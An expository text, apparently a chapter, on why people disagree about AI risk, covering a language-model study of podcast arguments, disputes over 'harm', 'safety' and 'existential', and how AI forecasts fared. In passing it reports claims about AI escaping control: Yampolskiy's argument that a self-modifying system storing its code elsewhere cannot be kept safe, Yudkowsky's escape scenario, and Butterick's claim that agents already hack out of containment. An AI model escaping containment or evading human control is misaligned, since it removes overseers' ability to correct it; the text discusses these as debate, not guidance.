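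Ruth and Daniel also want the audits, but they reject different premises of Karin's argument. Ruth rejects premise 6 because she sees no plausible route from capable AI to mass death. Daniel rejects premise 4 because he believes that foreign institutes already run the tests. Because Karin's premises are linked, either objection would defeat her argument, but neither would affect Owen's. If Karin also wanted the tests because they expose security flaws that thieves could use, Ruth's objection would not apply to that separate reason.

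### Mapping a podcast

People can draw maps like this by hand for a few colleagues. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to draw them for the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews that typically last two or three hours. They covered all but two of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, and extracted 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. A typical conclusion rests on four to seven premises, which the researchers sort into five types.

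| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | Share left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Routine office jobs can already go to software. | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | 4.9% |
| Causal | Automation widens gaps in wealth. | 32.3% |
| Definitional | True connection means being deeply seen and understood. | 39.7% |
| Evaluative | Real human interaction is preferable to AI interaction. | 42.5% |

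The notation resembles the one above. A plus sign joins premises that work together, an arrow means "implies", and a third symbol attaches a value judgement to an earlier premise. Four of the five premise types match questions on the list of six: definitions, forecasts, causes and values. The other two questions, priorities and procedure, have no matching type, so a premise about what to do first would presumably count as evaluative.

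About 76% of the conclusions depend on at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always state their forecasts but leave about four in ten of their values and definitions unstated. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers consider these uncontroversial or self-evident, perhaps wrongly. Optimists and pessimists on the same topic use a similar mix of premises, which counts against the idea that one side argues from evidence and the other from values.

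Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, performed each task separately. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source material and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about AI, then extracted the arguments from the summaries and labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about its topic. For three topics (existential risk, jobs and human relationships), they compared the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker.

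The models first classified each pair of conclusions by whether one person could hold both. They labeled 82% of 9,182 pairs on existential risk incompatible, but only 37% of 2,358 pairs on jobs and 26% of 1,030 pairs on relationships. So most pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about jobs did not contradict each other. For example, someone can believe that AI will free programmers from dull work and push down truckers' wages.

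### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Where two conclusions did conflict, the models identified the clashing premises and classified each clash as *root* or *derivative*. A root disagreement would remain even if the speakers settled all their others, while a derivative one would disappear once the speakers settled its root. This is the placing test again, except that a model predicts what the speakers would do.

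The study's main example compares two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared on separate episodes. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a series of slightly smarter systems, so engineers can add guardrails at each stage. He also argues that many groups will be building AI, and that the good systems can fight any that go rogue. He compares this process to the development of the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, without starting from a general theory of safety.

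Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, because permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. The models add a premise he left unstated, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. The argument's other premises are that the system could modify itself and store parts of its code elsewhere, and that an existential risk allows no second chance.

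| What they disagree about | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Will capability arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? | Forecast | Root |
| Can good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? | Causal | Root |
| Does the history of countermeasures apply to risks that allow no second chance? | Factual | Root |
| Can step-by-step guardrails ensure lasting safety? | Causal | Derives from the first |
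| Can developers guarantee that an AI system will obey? | Factual | Derives from the first |
| Does improving AI make it easier to control? | Causal | Derives from the first |
| Is the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine the better comparison? | Causal | Derives from the first |

Readers who repeat the thought experiment may get a different result. If Yampolskiy came to agree that superintelligence will arrive gradually, at least two of the "derivative" disagreements would probably remain. His argument about bugs does not depend on speed, since a program that changes itself slowly is still impossible to verify for all time.

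The second and third roots also look less independent than the table suggests, because both set LeCun against the same premise, that existential risks allow no second chance. That premise is true by definition, and LeCun could accept it and still expect other AI systems to stop a rogue one before the damage became permanent. If so, the third root is a disagreement about causes, although the models labelled it factual.

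Part of the conflict may be over what counts as control. LeCun says the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. An airline manages the risk of crashes without guaranteeing that there will never be one. Yampolskiy would reply that a single failure of AI could be catastrophic, but the two men could still be using different standards. The models, however, did not label any of the seven disagreements as definitional.

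Koçak and colleagues say that the pair do not disagree about values, because both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is surely right about the two men, but it is the researchers' own interpretation, since none of the 23 premises that the models extracted for this comparison is a value judgment. People who agree that extinction is unacceptable can also disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in its probability, as Karin and Owen do.

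### What divides each debate

The study repeated this comparison for thousands of pairs. The next table gives each type's average share of root disagreements and, in brackets, its share of all the premises in the same arguments. The two figures would match if people were equally likely to disagree about any premise.

| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
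| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Causes and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement on existential risk and more than four-fifths on jobs. The guests cite many facts but seldom disagree about them. Values account for three in ten roots in the debate about relationships, a much larger share than on existential risk or jobs. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who created the companion chatbot Replika, reports that 80% of conversations make users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute such measurements but prefers real human interaction.

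Each conclusion appears in many pairs, so the 7,477 pairs on existential risk in this table are not independent observations. The researchers therefore resampled the conclusions rather than the pairs. On existential risk, this puts the excess of causal roots over the bracketed figure between 6.4 and 16.9 percentage points, and the excess of forecasts between 11.1 and 19.0. The results on relationships are much less certain because they rest on 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the excess of values and definitions there could be due to chance.

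Averages also hide pairs that differ from the pattern. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect automation to eliminate jobs. They disagree on two causal questions, whether the gains will spread and whether the damage will correct itself. They also have two root disagreements that the models classed as evaluative, over whether the change is desirable and whether it calls for urgent action even if it is beneficial on average. People who worry about lost work because of what society owes those who lose out would recognise Dalio's side.

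Another pair does not fit the five types well. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable and therefore not science, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, describes a specific way a system might escape. The models recorded one factual root and one causal root. The researchers comment that the dispute is partly about "what kind of claim is admissible as evidence", and concede that their types do not separate this from an ordinary disagreement. Prelli made much the same objection to the classical questions.

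### How far to trust the models

Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from thirty of the summaries and then reviewed the models' extractions. In November 2025, one or both of them had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026, they reviewed a new set that the researchers had produced from the same summaries. Both students accepted 196 of the 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. This is a good result, although some of the improvement may come from reusing the same thirty summaries.

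The students did not check the later steps, in which the models decided who contradicted whom and which disagreements were roots. The study reports only how often the models agreed with one another on those steps. On existential risk, both worker models had found the disagreement in 74% of cases, and both matched the final decision about roots in 73%. Agreement would not reveal a mistake that all three models tend to make. The broad contrast between causes and values is large enough to hold despite many errors, but the division into roots and derivatives is less certain. Without that division, values would make up 16% of all disagreements on existential risk, rather than 11% of the roots.

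A text-based method might also miss conflicts over values that speakers never voiced. The researchers reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that forecasters who spent months arguing with opponents in an adversarial collaboration also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. The second reply is stronger, because those forecasters could ask each other what they meant. When a model fills a gap in an argument, it will tend to add a premise that few people would dispute. For example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that AI designed to capture human intimacy could destroy the foundations of society, and the models added the premise that this would be extremely undesirable. If the models give both sides values this uncontroversial, the argument maps will show little conflict over them.

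### Optimists are not the present-harms camp

The study compares optimists and pessimists about the same risk. It omits the comparison most relevant to AI policy, between the present-harms and catastrophic-risk camps, who disagree about which of two risks should come first. A conclusion can also count as optimistic on one topic and pessimistic on another. The roboticist Sergey Levine's view is that current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from AI that is too capable. The models labelled this view optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the reliability of AI.

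The same thing happens to arguments about present harms. When the researchers catalogued the causal stories on each side of the existential-risk debate, they found four speakers who say the real danger is AI amplifying bias, fraud and inequality, and another four who say fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out concrete concerns. Both groups appear on the optimistic side, alongside people who think superintelligence is not close. The pessimistic side includes only one argument that talk of superintelligence obscures present harm. The category of optimists therefore mixes sceptics who are relaxed about AI with people alarmed by what it is doing now. A finding that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about causes and forecasts may be true of the sceptics but tell us little about someone like Mollick, who accepts that the danger is real and still wants attention elsewhere.

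The choice of podcast limits the findings too. One host selected the guests, and the models assigned 209 conclusions to existential risk but only 57 to surveillance and 50 to bias and discrimination. The study did not compare opposing arguments on either of those two topics. It also pools interviews from eight years, during which AI changed greatly. Some disagreements over forecasts may exist only because one guest spoke years before the other. Dalio, for example, spoke in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367.

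One pair in the debate about jobs comes close to the dispute between the camps. The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded that talk of aligning future superhuman AI distracts from immediate problems such as job displacement. The economist Paul Krugman concluded that current automation is not a different kind of threat from earlier changes. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible but found no premises that clashed. Krugman's premises were all about whether machines are eliminating jobs at an unprecedented rate, and Ng's were about which problems deserve attention.

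## Definitions: what counts as harm, catastrophe and safety

People who argue about AI policy often don't define "harm" or "safety", and their opponents may use the words differently. Two campaigners can therefore agree on every fact and still contradict each other, or sign the same statement and mean different things by it. Some of these disputes end once everyone explains what they mean. Others continue because the parties also disagree about something else, or because money or legal power depends on how a word is defined.

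### Near-term and long-term

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI system is, when its effects arrive, how certain and well understood those effects are, and how large they could be.

Writers sometimes define near-term AI issues by date but long-term ones by capability. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. A harm that today's systems will cause only after decades fits neither definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such harms, for example inequality that becomes irreversible because algorithms keep reproducing it. They say most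 of their own research falls into this gap.

The labels also lead people to rebut arguments nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important and feasible it was to start work on the problem. That is mostly a question of priorities, although the exchange looked like a dispute over when superhuman AI would arrive.

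People may also choose the same "near-term" problem for different reasons. One person may think that people alive today have a special claim to help, another that advanced AI is too hard to predict. Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was more about whether anyone can do useful work on such a poorly understood problem than about when it will arise. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the tension between working on what is certain and working on what could be extreme may be a central cause of the division between the camps.

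### Existential, catastrophic and extreme

People on both sides are just as imprecise about the scale of harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from each. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without clearly separating them. On the other side, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

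Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" mainly to mean human extinction, because most of the public argument is about extinction. This would make claims easier to compare, but it leaves out permanent collapse and the inescapable dystopias that philosophers such as Toby Ord include. Someone who fears that AI will leave people alive but permanently powerless would need another term for that risk.

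Kamala Harris, then US vice president, stretched the term in the opposite direction. The day before she attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people call these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity. Millions of deaths, however, would not endanger humanity's existence. She then described a pensioner who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about the family of a father whom police wrongly jail after a biased facial-recognition match, and about democracy under a flood of disinformation.

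### Harm

"Harm" can mean an injury to a particular person, an unjust pattern across society, or exposure to a risk. The present-harms camp often combines injuries and patterns. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests alongside routine discrimination in housing. A wrongful arrest has an obvious victim, but if hiring software rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, no single applicant may be able to show that she would otherwise have got the job. Someone who counts only injuries could therefore miss the problem.

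Some complaints about AI are hard to describe as harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *What Is AI Safety?* that much ethical work on AI concerns power and legitimacy. A benefits office that refuses to explain its decisions may be treating people wrongly even when every decision is correct.

The two camps are hardest to separate on exposure to risk. A company that releases a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe injures nobody unless something goes wrong. Yet most people think a drunk driver wrongs other road users even if he gets home without hitting anyone. If exposing people to a serious risk is itself a harm, AI developers may already be harming everyone, and the catastrophic-risk camp is also concerned with a present harm. Jacob Coxon's complaint that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" can be read as an objection to that present harm.

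This affects Owen, who chose the audits because he thinks a government owes more to people it is already wronging. Karin, who chose the tests, could reply that a government wrongs its citizens when it lets companies put their lives at risk. Owen might answer that a risk of one in a million is too small to wrong anyone, since people impose such risks on each other whenever they drive. They would still accept the same estimates, but they would have found a disagreement about values that was hidden by their use of the word "harm".

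### Safety

In its narrow sense, AI safety means preventing catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad sense, in which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often speak and act as if the narrow one were true. A 2024 paper whose authors include several prominent AI researchers describes "the AI safety problem" as the threat that advanced AI poses to human survival or control. Even the broad sense leaves out work that aims at justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or at new ways for people to flourish.

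They first argue that the narrow sense divides work that belongs together. Most technical safety research studies existing models, and its methods rarely depend on the size of the harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text that developers trained it on.

They also argue that the narrow sense leads to more harm because it automatically gives research on non-catastrophic harms a low priority and keeps people who understand those harms out of safety policy discussions. If two teams ran similar experiments on today's models, only the team that claimed its results would carry over to future systems would count as doing safety research. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting rules for the products they already sell.

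The best reply is that catastrophe research would lose out in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority. They say funders would still choose it if it reduced harm more effectively than other work, though they suspect it does not. Their case for the definition assumes that funders can judge merit fairly, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede elsewhere that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A funder may well choose a tool that measurably reduces wrongful benefit refusals over a method for controlling a machine that nobody has built, even if the method would prevent more harm on average. A separate field with its own money would protect catastrophe research from that bias.

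Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison also favours their side, because they imagine a broad field that ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent, which no real field can do. However, the need for protected funding doesn't show that the word "safety" should be reserved for catastrophe research, since a field called "catastrophe prevention" could have a protected budget too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would also oppose that field, because they object to separating the research under any name. Their dispute with defenders of the narrow sense is therefore largely about how to organise research when some of its results are hard to measure.

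Researchers use "safety" more broadly than the public debate suggests. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and papers that directly discussed existential risk fell into the smallest. The method partly explains this, because the search included "robust" and "align" as well as "safe" and left out forums such as LessWrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's later study of how little the two fields engage with each other also largely left out such forums. Independently of the count, they warn that if people equate safety with preventing extinction, those who doubt the forecasts may resist safety measures that would also prevent ordinary failures.

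### Four hard cases

The table places four cases on Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions and adds the camp whose vocabulary fits each one best.

| Case | AI system | Timing of effects | Certainty | Scale | Best-fitting vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare-benefits scandal | Already used | Past and continuing | High | Tens of thousands of families | Present-harms |
| Minab school strike | Already used | Past | Deaths certain, AI's part disputed | 157 deaths, by a UN count | Mostly present-harms |
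| AI-assisted pandemic | Near-future | Perhaps within years | Low | Perhaps millions of deaths | Catastrophic-risk |
| Slow loss of human influence | Present and future | Over decades | Low | Possibly everyone | Parts of both |

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. Officials used a risk-scoring program that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The present-harms camp can fully describe this case as discrimination and injury to families. The catastrophic-risk camp has no special term for it, and it counts as a safety failure only in the broad sense. The label "AI harm" is debatable, because harsh repayment rules and human investigators did much of the damage.

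That question is harder to answer for Minab. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a primary school there. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The headline of Erfan's newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), goes further than its text, a summary of the Bloomberg investigation in which officials list overreliance on AI as one cause alongside outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's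 findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October.

Petraeus's account is that an AI system did not decide on the Minab strike, and Bloomberg's is that AI contributed to it. Both could be true, in which case the strike was an AI harm only if the term includes harms to which AI contributed. The dispute is therefore partly about words and partly about what happened, which only the unpublished evidence can settle. The present-harms camp can describe the strike as a killing that involved a system in use. That camp usually focuses less on war than on bias, surveillance and lost work, although Buolamwini, in an essay reposted as AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, includes lethal autonomous weapons and supports a ban on them. The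 death toll is terrible but far below what the catastrophic-risk camp usually means by a catastrophe.

The catastrophic-risk camp's vocabulary fits cases like an engineered pandemic. Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI could help an attacker by designing deadlier pathogens and by giving expert knowledge to people who lack it. Such a pandemic wouldn't require superintelligence and could happen soon, so "long-term" is the wrong word for it. The present-harms camp has little to say about such a pandemic before it happens, unless exposure to risk counts as harm.

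Both camps have difficulty classifying a slow loss of human influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a scenario from Kulveit and colleagues in which economies, cultures and states gradually stop serving human preferences, until people cannot "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The present-harms camp can describe parts of this process, such as lost work and the concentration of power, but has no name for the whole. In the catastrophic-risk camp, a permanent loss of influence counts as existential under Ord's definition but not under the extinction-only definition, and the word "catastrophe" suggests a single event.

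"Loss of control" seems a better name, though it usually means that humans can no longer restrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. People can have it at some levels of life and lack it at others, and they can lose it without any AI system gaining it. By that definition, the Dutch parents lost control at the level of their household budgets. The term then covers a central case for each camp, but it would also cover many serious bureaucratic errors. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

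### Banning the word

William James described a group of people arguing about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps moving to the opposite side of the trunk. He does if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

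In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from disagreement about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and its synonyms, then ask the parties to say what they disagree about. If they can find another sentence that they really dispute, and settling it would settle the original argument, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If they can't, it probably is. The test can fail for very basic words such as "good", because people may be unable to state a real disagreement without them. It resembles the placing test from stasis theory, since both are ways to find which agreement would end the dispute.

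Häggström accepts the sentence "AI is an existential threat", and Whittaker rejects it. Their dispute is about more than the word "existential", because they would still disagree if asked whether AI might kill everyone.

Suppose Harris debates someone who uses "existential" only for extinction. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with two numbered ones. Let "existential-1" mean "able to end humanity" and "existential-2" mean "able to ruin a person's life". Both debaters would agree that a faulty healthcare algorithm is existential-2 and not existential-1, so their dispute over the word is verbal. They may also disagree about how much attention the government should give the pensioner, but that is a separate dispute, since her opponent could want to help him urgently and still refuse to call his problem existential.

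The test also exposes false agreement. The Center for AI Safety could agree with the Jacobin article that "AI poses an existential risk", but the Center would mean extinction, while the article's use of the term includes extreme disruption of the labour market.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research on biased hiring software as AI safety research, but a defender of the narrow sense of "safety" would not. Without using the word, both could agree that the research may reduce discrimination and does little to prevent extinction. They might still disagree about whether a government institute for testing AI should employ the people who do this research, or whether catastrophe research needs its own funding. These disagreements explain why they care about the label.

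### When the label carries money and power

Chalmers thinks some verbal disputes matter. A court may have to decide what counts as murder, and calling an act "torture" can change how a community judges it. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call an argument over how people should use a word a "metalinguistic negotiation". In their example, two cooks agree on how a chili tastes but argue about whether it is "spicy" because the answer decides whether they add more spice.

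Governments negotiate over the meaning of "safety" in the same way. A White House briefing listed defining AI safety among the goals of Harris's London speech (American Presidency Project, 2023). In the speech, she defined it as covering the full spectrum of risk and announced a US AI Safety Institute. Britain took a narrower view in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias.

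"Catastrophic" can also have legal force. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and if the model contributes in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The engineered pandemic clearly qualifies. Minab meets the death threshold but probably not the other conditions, particularly if a human made the final decision. A slow loss of influence does not qualify, however many people it affects, because it involves no single incident.

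People can settle what a word covers and still disagree about values. In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, the philosopher Teresa Marques argues that negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Suppose parliament gives the regulator money "for AI safety", and a court rules that Owen's audits qualify. Owen could then spend the money on them, but Karin would have the same reasons as before to prefer the tests. Parliament could have avoided the lawsuit by leaving out the word "safety" and setting separate budgets for wrongful benefit decisions and engineered pandemics. But it would still have had to decide how much to give each, which is what Karin and Owen disagree about.

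## Forecasts: how capable AI will become, and how soon

People who argue about where AI is heading usually treat three questions as one: what AI can do now, what it will be able to do and when, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. An answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. Ruth, on the regulator's staff, expects very capable models but no catastrophe. Somebody else might find today's chatbots clumsy and still fear what developers will build in ten years. People within each camp disagree on all three questions, although the camps seem to differ most about the chance of catastrophe.

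### What AI can do now

After a conference in Berkeley, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI reported that many people there expected human-level AI soon. At the other extreme, the writer described sceptics who consider AI "not just overhyped but practically useless".

Emily Bender is close to the sceptical end. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers protein-folding software, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots, and she regards lumping them together as part of the sales pitch. Bender and Muldowney call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026).

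Other critics of present harms see the technology differently. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer, has been suing AI companies since 2022 for training models on copyrighted work. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he accepts that AI agents can already hack their way out of containment. He dismisses most media scenarios as science fiction. But he wrote in 2024 that failed alignment was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malignant machine was, and he now thinks that prediction is "ripening". Critics of present harms therefore disagree with one another about what AI can do now. People worried about catastrophic risk probably disagree less about this, since anyone who thought current systems useless would have less reason to fear their successors.

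Some arguments about present harms depend on the claim that current AI systems do not work as their sellers say. This claim is empirical and needs testing, just as a forecast of superintelligence does.

Skepticism about claimed AI capabilities often holds up for particular products. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis.

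The premise no longer holds as a claim about AI in general. AI scored 40% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He writes that AI also seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a few famous open questions in mathematics, that September, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

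Those successes in mathematics are weak evidence of how well AI would work in a welfare office. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A proof is easier to check than a decision about someone's benefits, so a critic can accept the mathematical results and still doubt software that decides benefits.

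Some present harms get worse when AI works well. Accurate facial recognition makes surveillance more effective, and a chatbot that translates well is a greater threat to translators' jobs. Someone who says both that AI doesn't work and that it is taking people's jobs therefore needs another premise, such as that employers will accept worse work if it is cheap enough, which may well be true. Narayanan and Kapoor reported substantial job losses in a few occupations, including translation and copywriting, while Todd found no large effect on total employment by October 2026. This evidence supports the claim that translators have lost work to AI, but not yet the claim that AI has caused mass unemployment.

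### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people predicted threats to humanity. Some were experts on a particular threat, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

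| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters especially. All four results depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong on every row.

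The experts' forecasts were closer on AI, but that may not mean they understood it better. In the same tournament, both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which happened to be the better guess only for AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

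Todd scored forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026 and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. His own record is useful because many readers called it hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He then predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier than he expected. He says that after progress sped up in 2024, he hedged by forecasting a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

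Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard in about 2054. The median expert on a newer panel was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). An early success is consistent with that forecast, but few people who hold it would have expected one within a year.

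Bold predictions have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve highly publicised forecasts. Five had come due by August 2026, and only one, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, was graded a hit. The misses included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete (Hinton), that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk), and that AI agents would join the workforce that year (Sam Altman).

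Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic seems to conflict with this, partly because the ledger collects the loudest predictions rather than a fair sample. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months arrives in six to eighteen months. Altman's agents may be an example. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) could write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

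Very few people overestimated the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They were grading their own work. The 70% to 90% that Todd quotes comes from a later update by the same group, so it isn't an independent check either.

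### Two forecasts that look twenty years apart

The AI Futures Project team that wrote *AI 2027* brought its dates sharply forward in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was forecasting a different milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expects it in 2050.

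| Milestone | Definition | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | An AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
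| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panel members agree that a system on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | It happens before 2100, to which both groups give 80% |

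Someone could consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and AGI, as the panel defines it, in 2050. The first has to be good at only one job in one kind of company, while AGI has to be good at every desk job, be on sale at a reasonable price and convince most of the panel that it qualifies.

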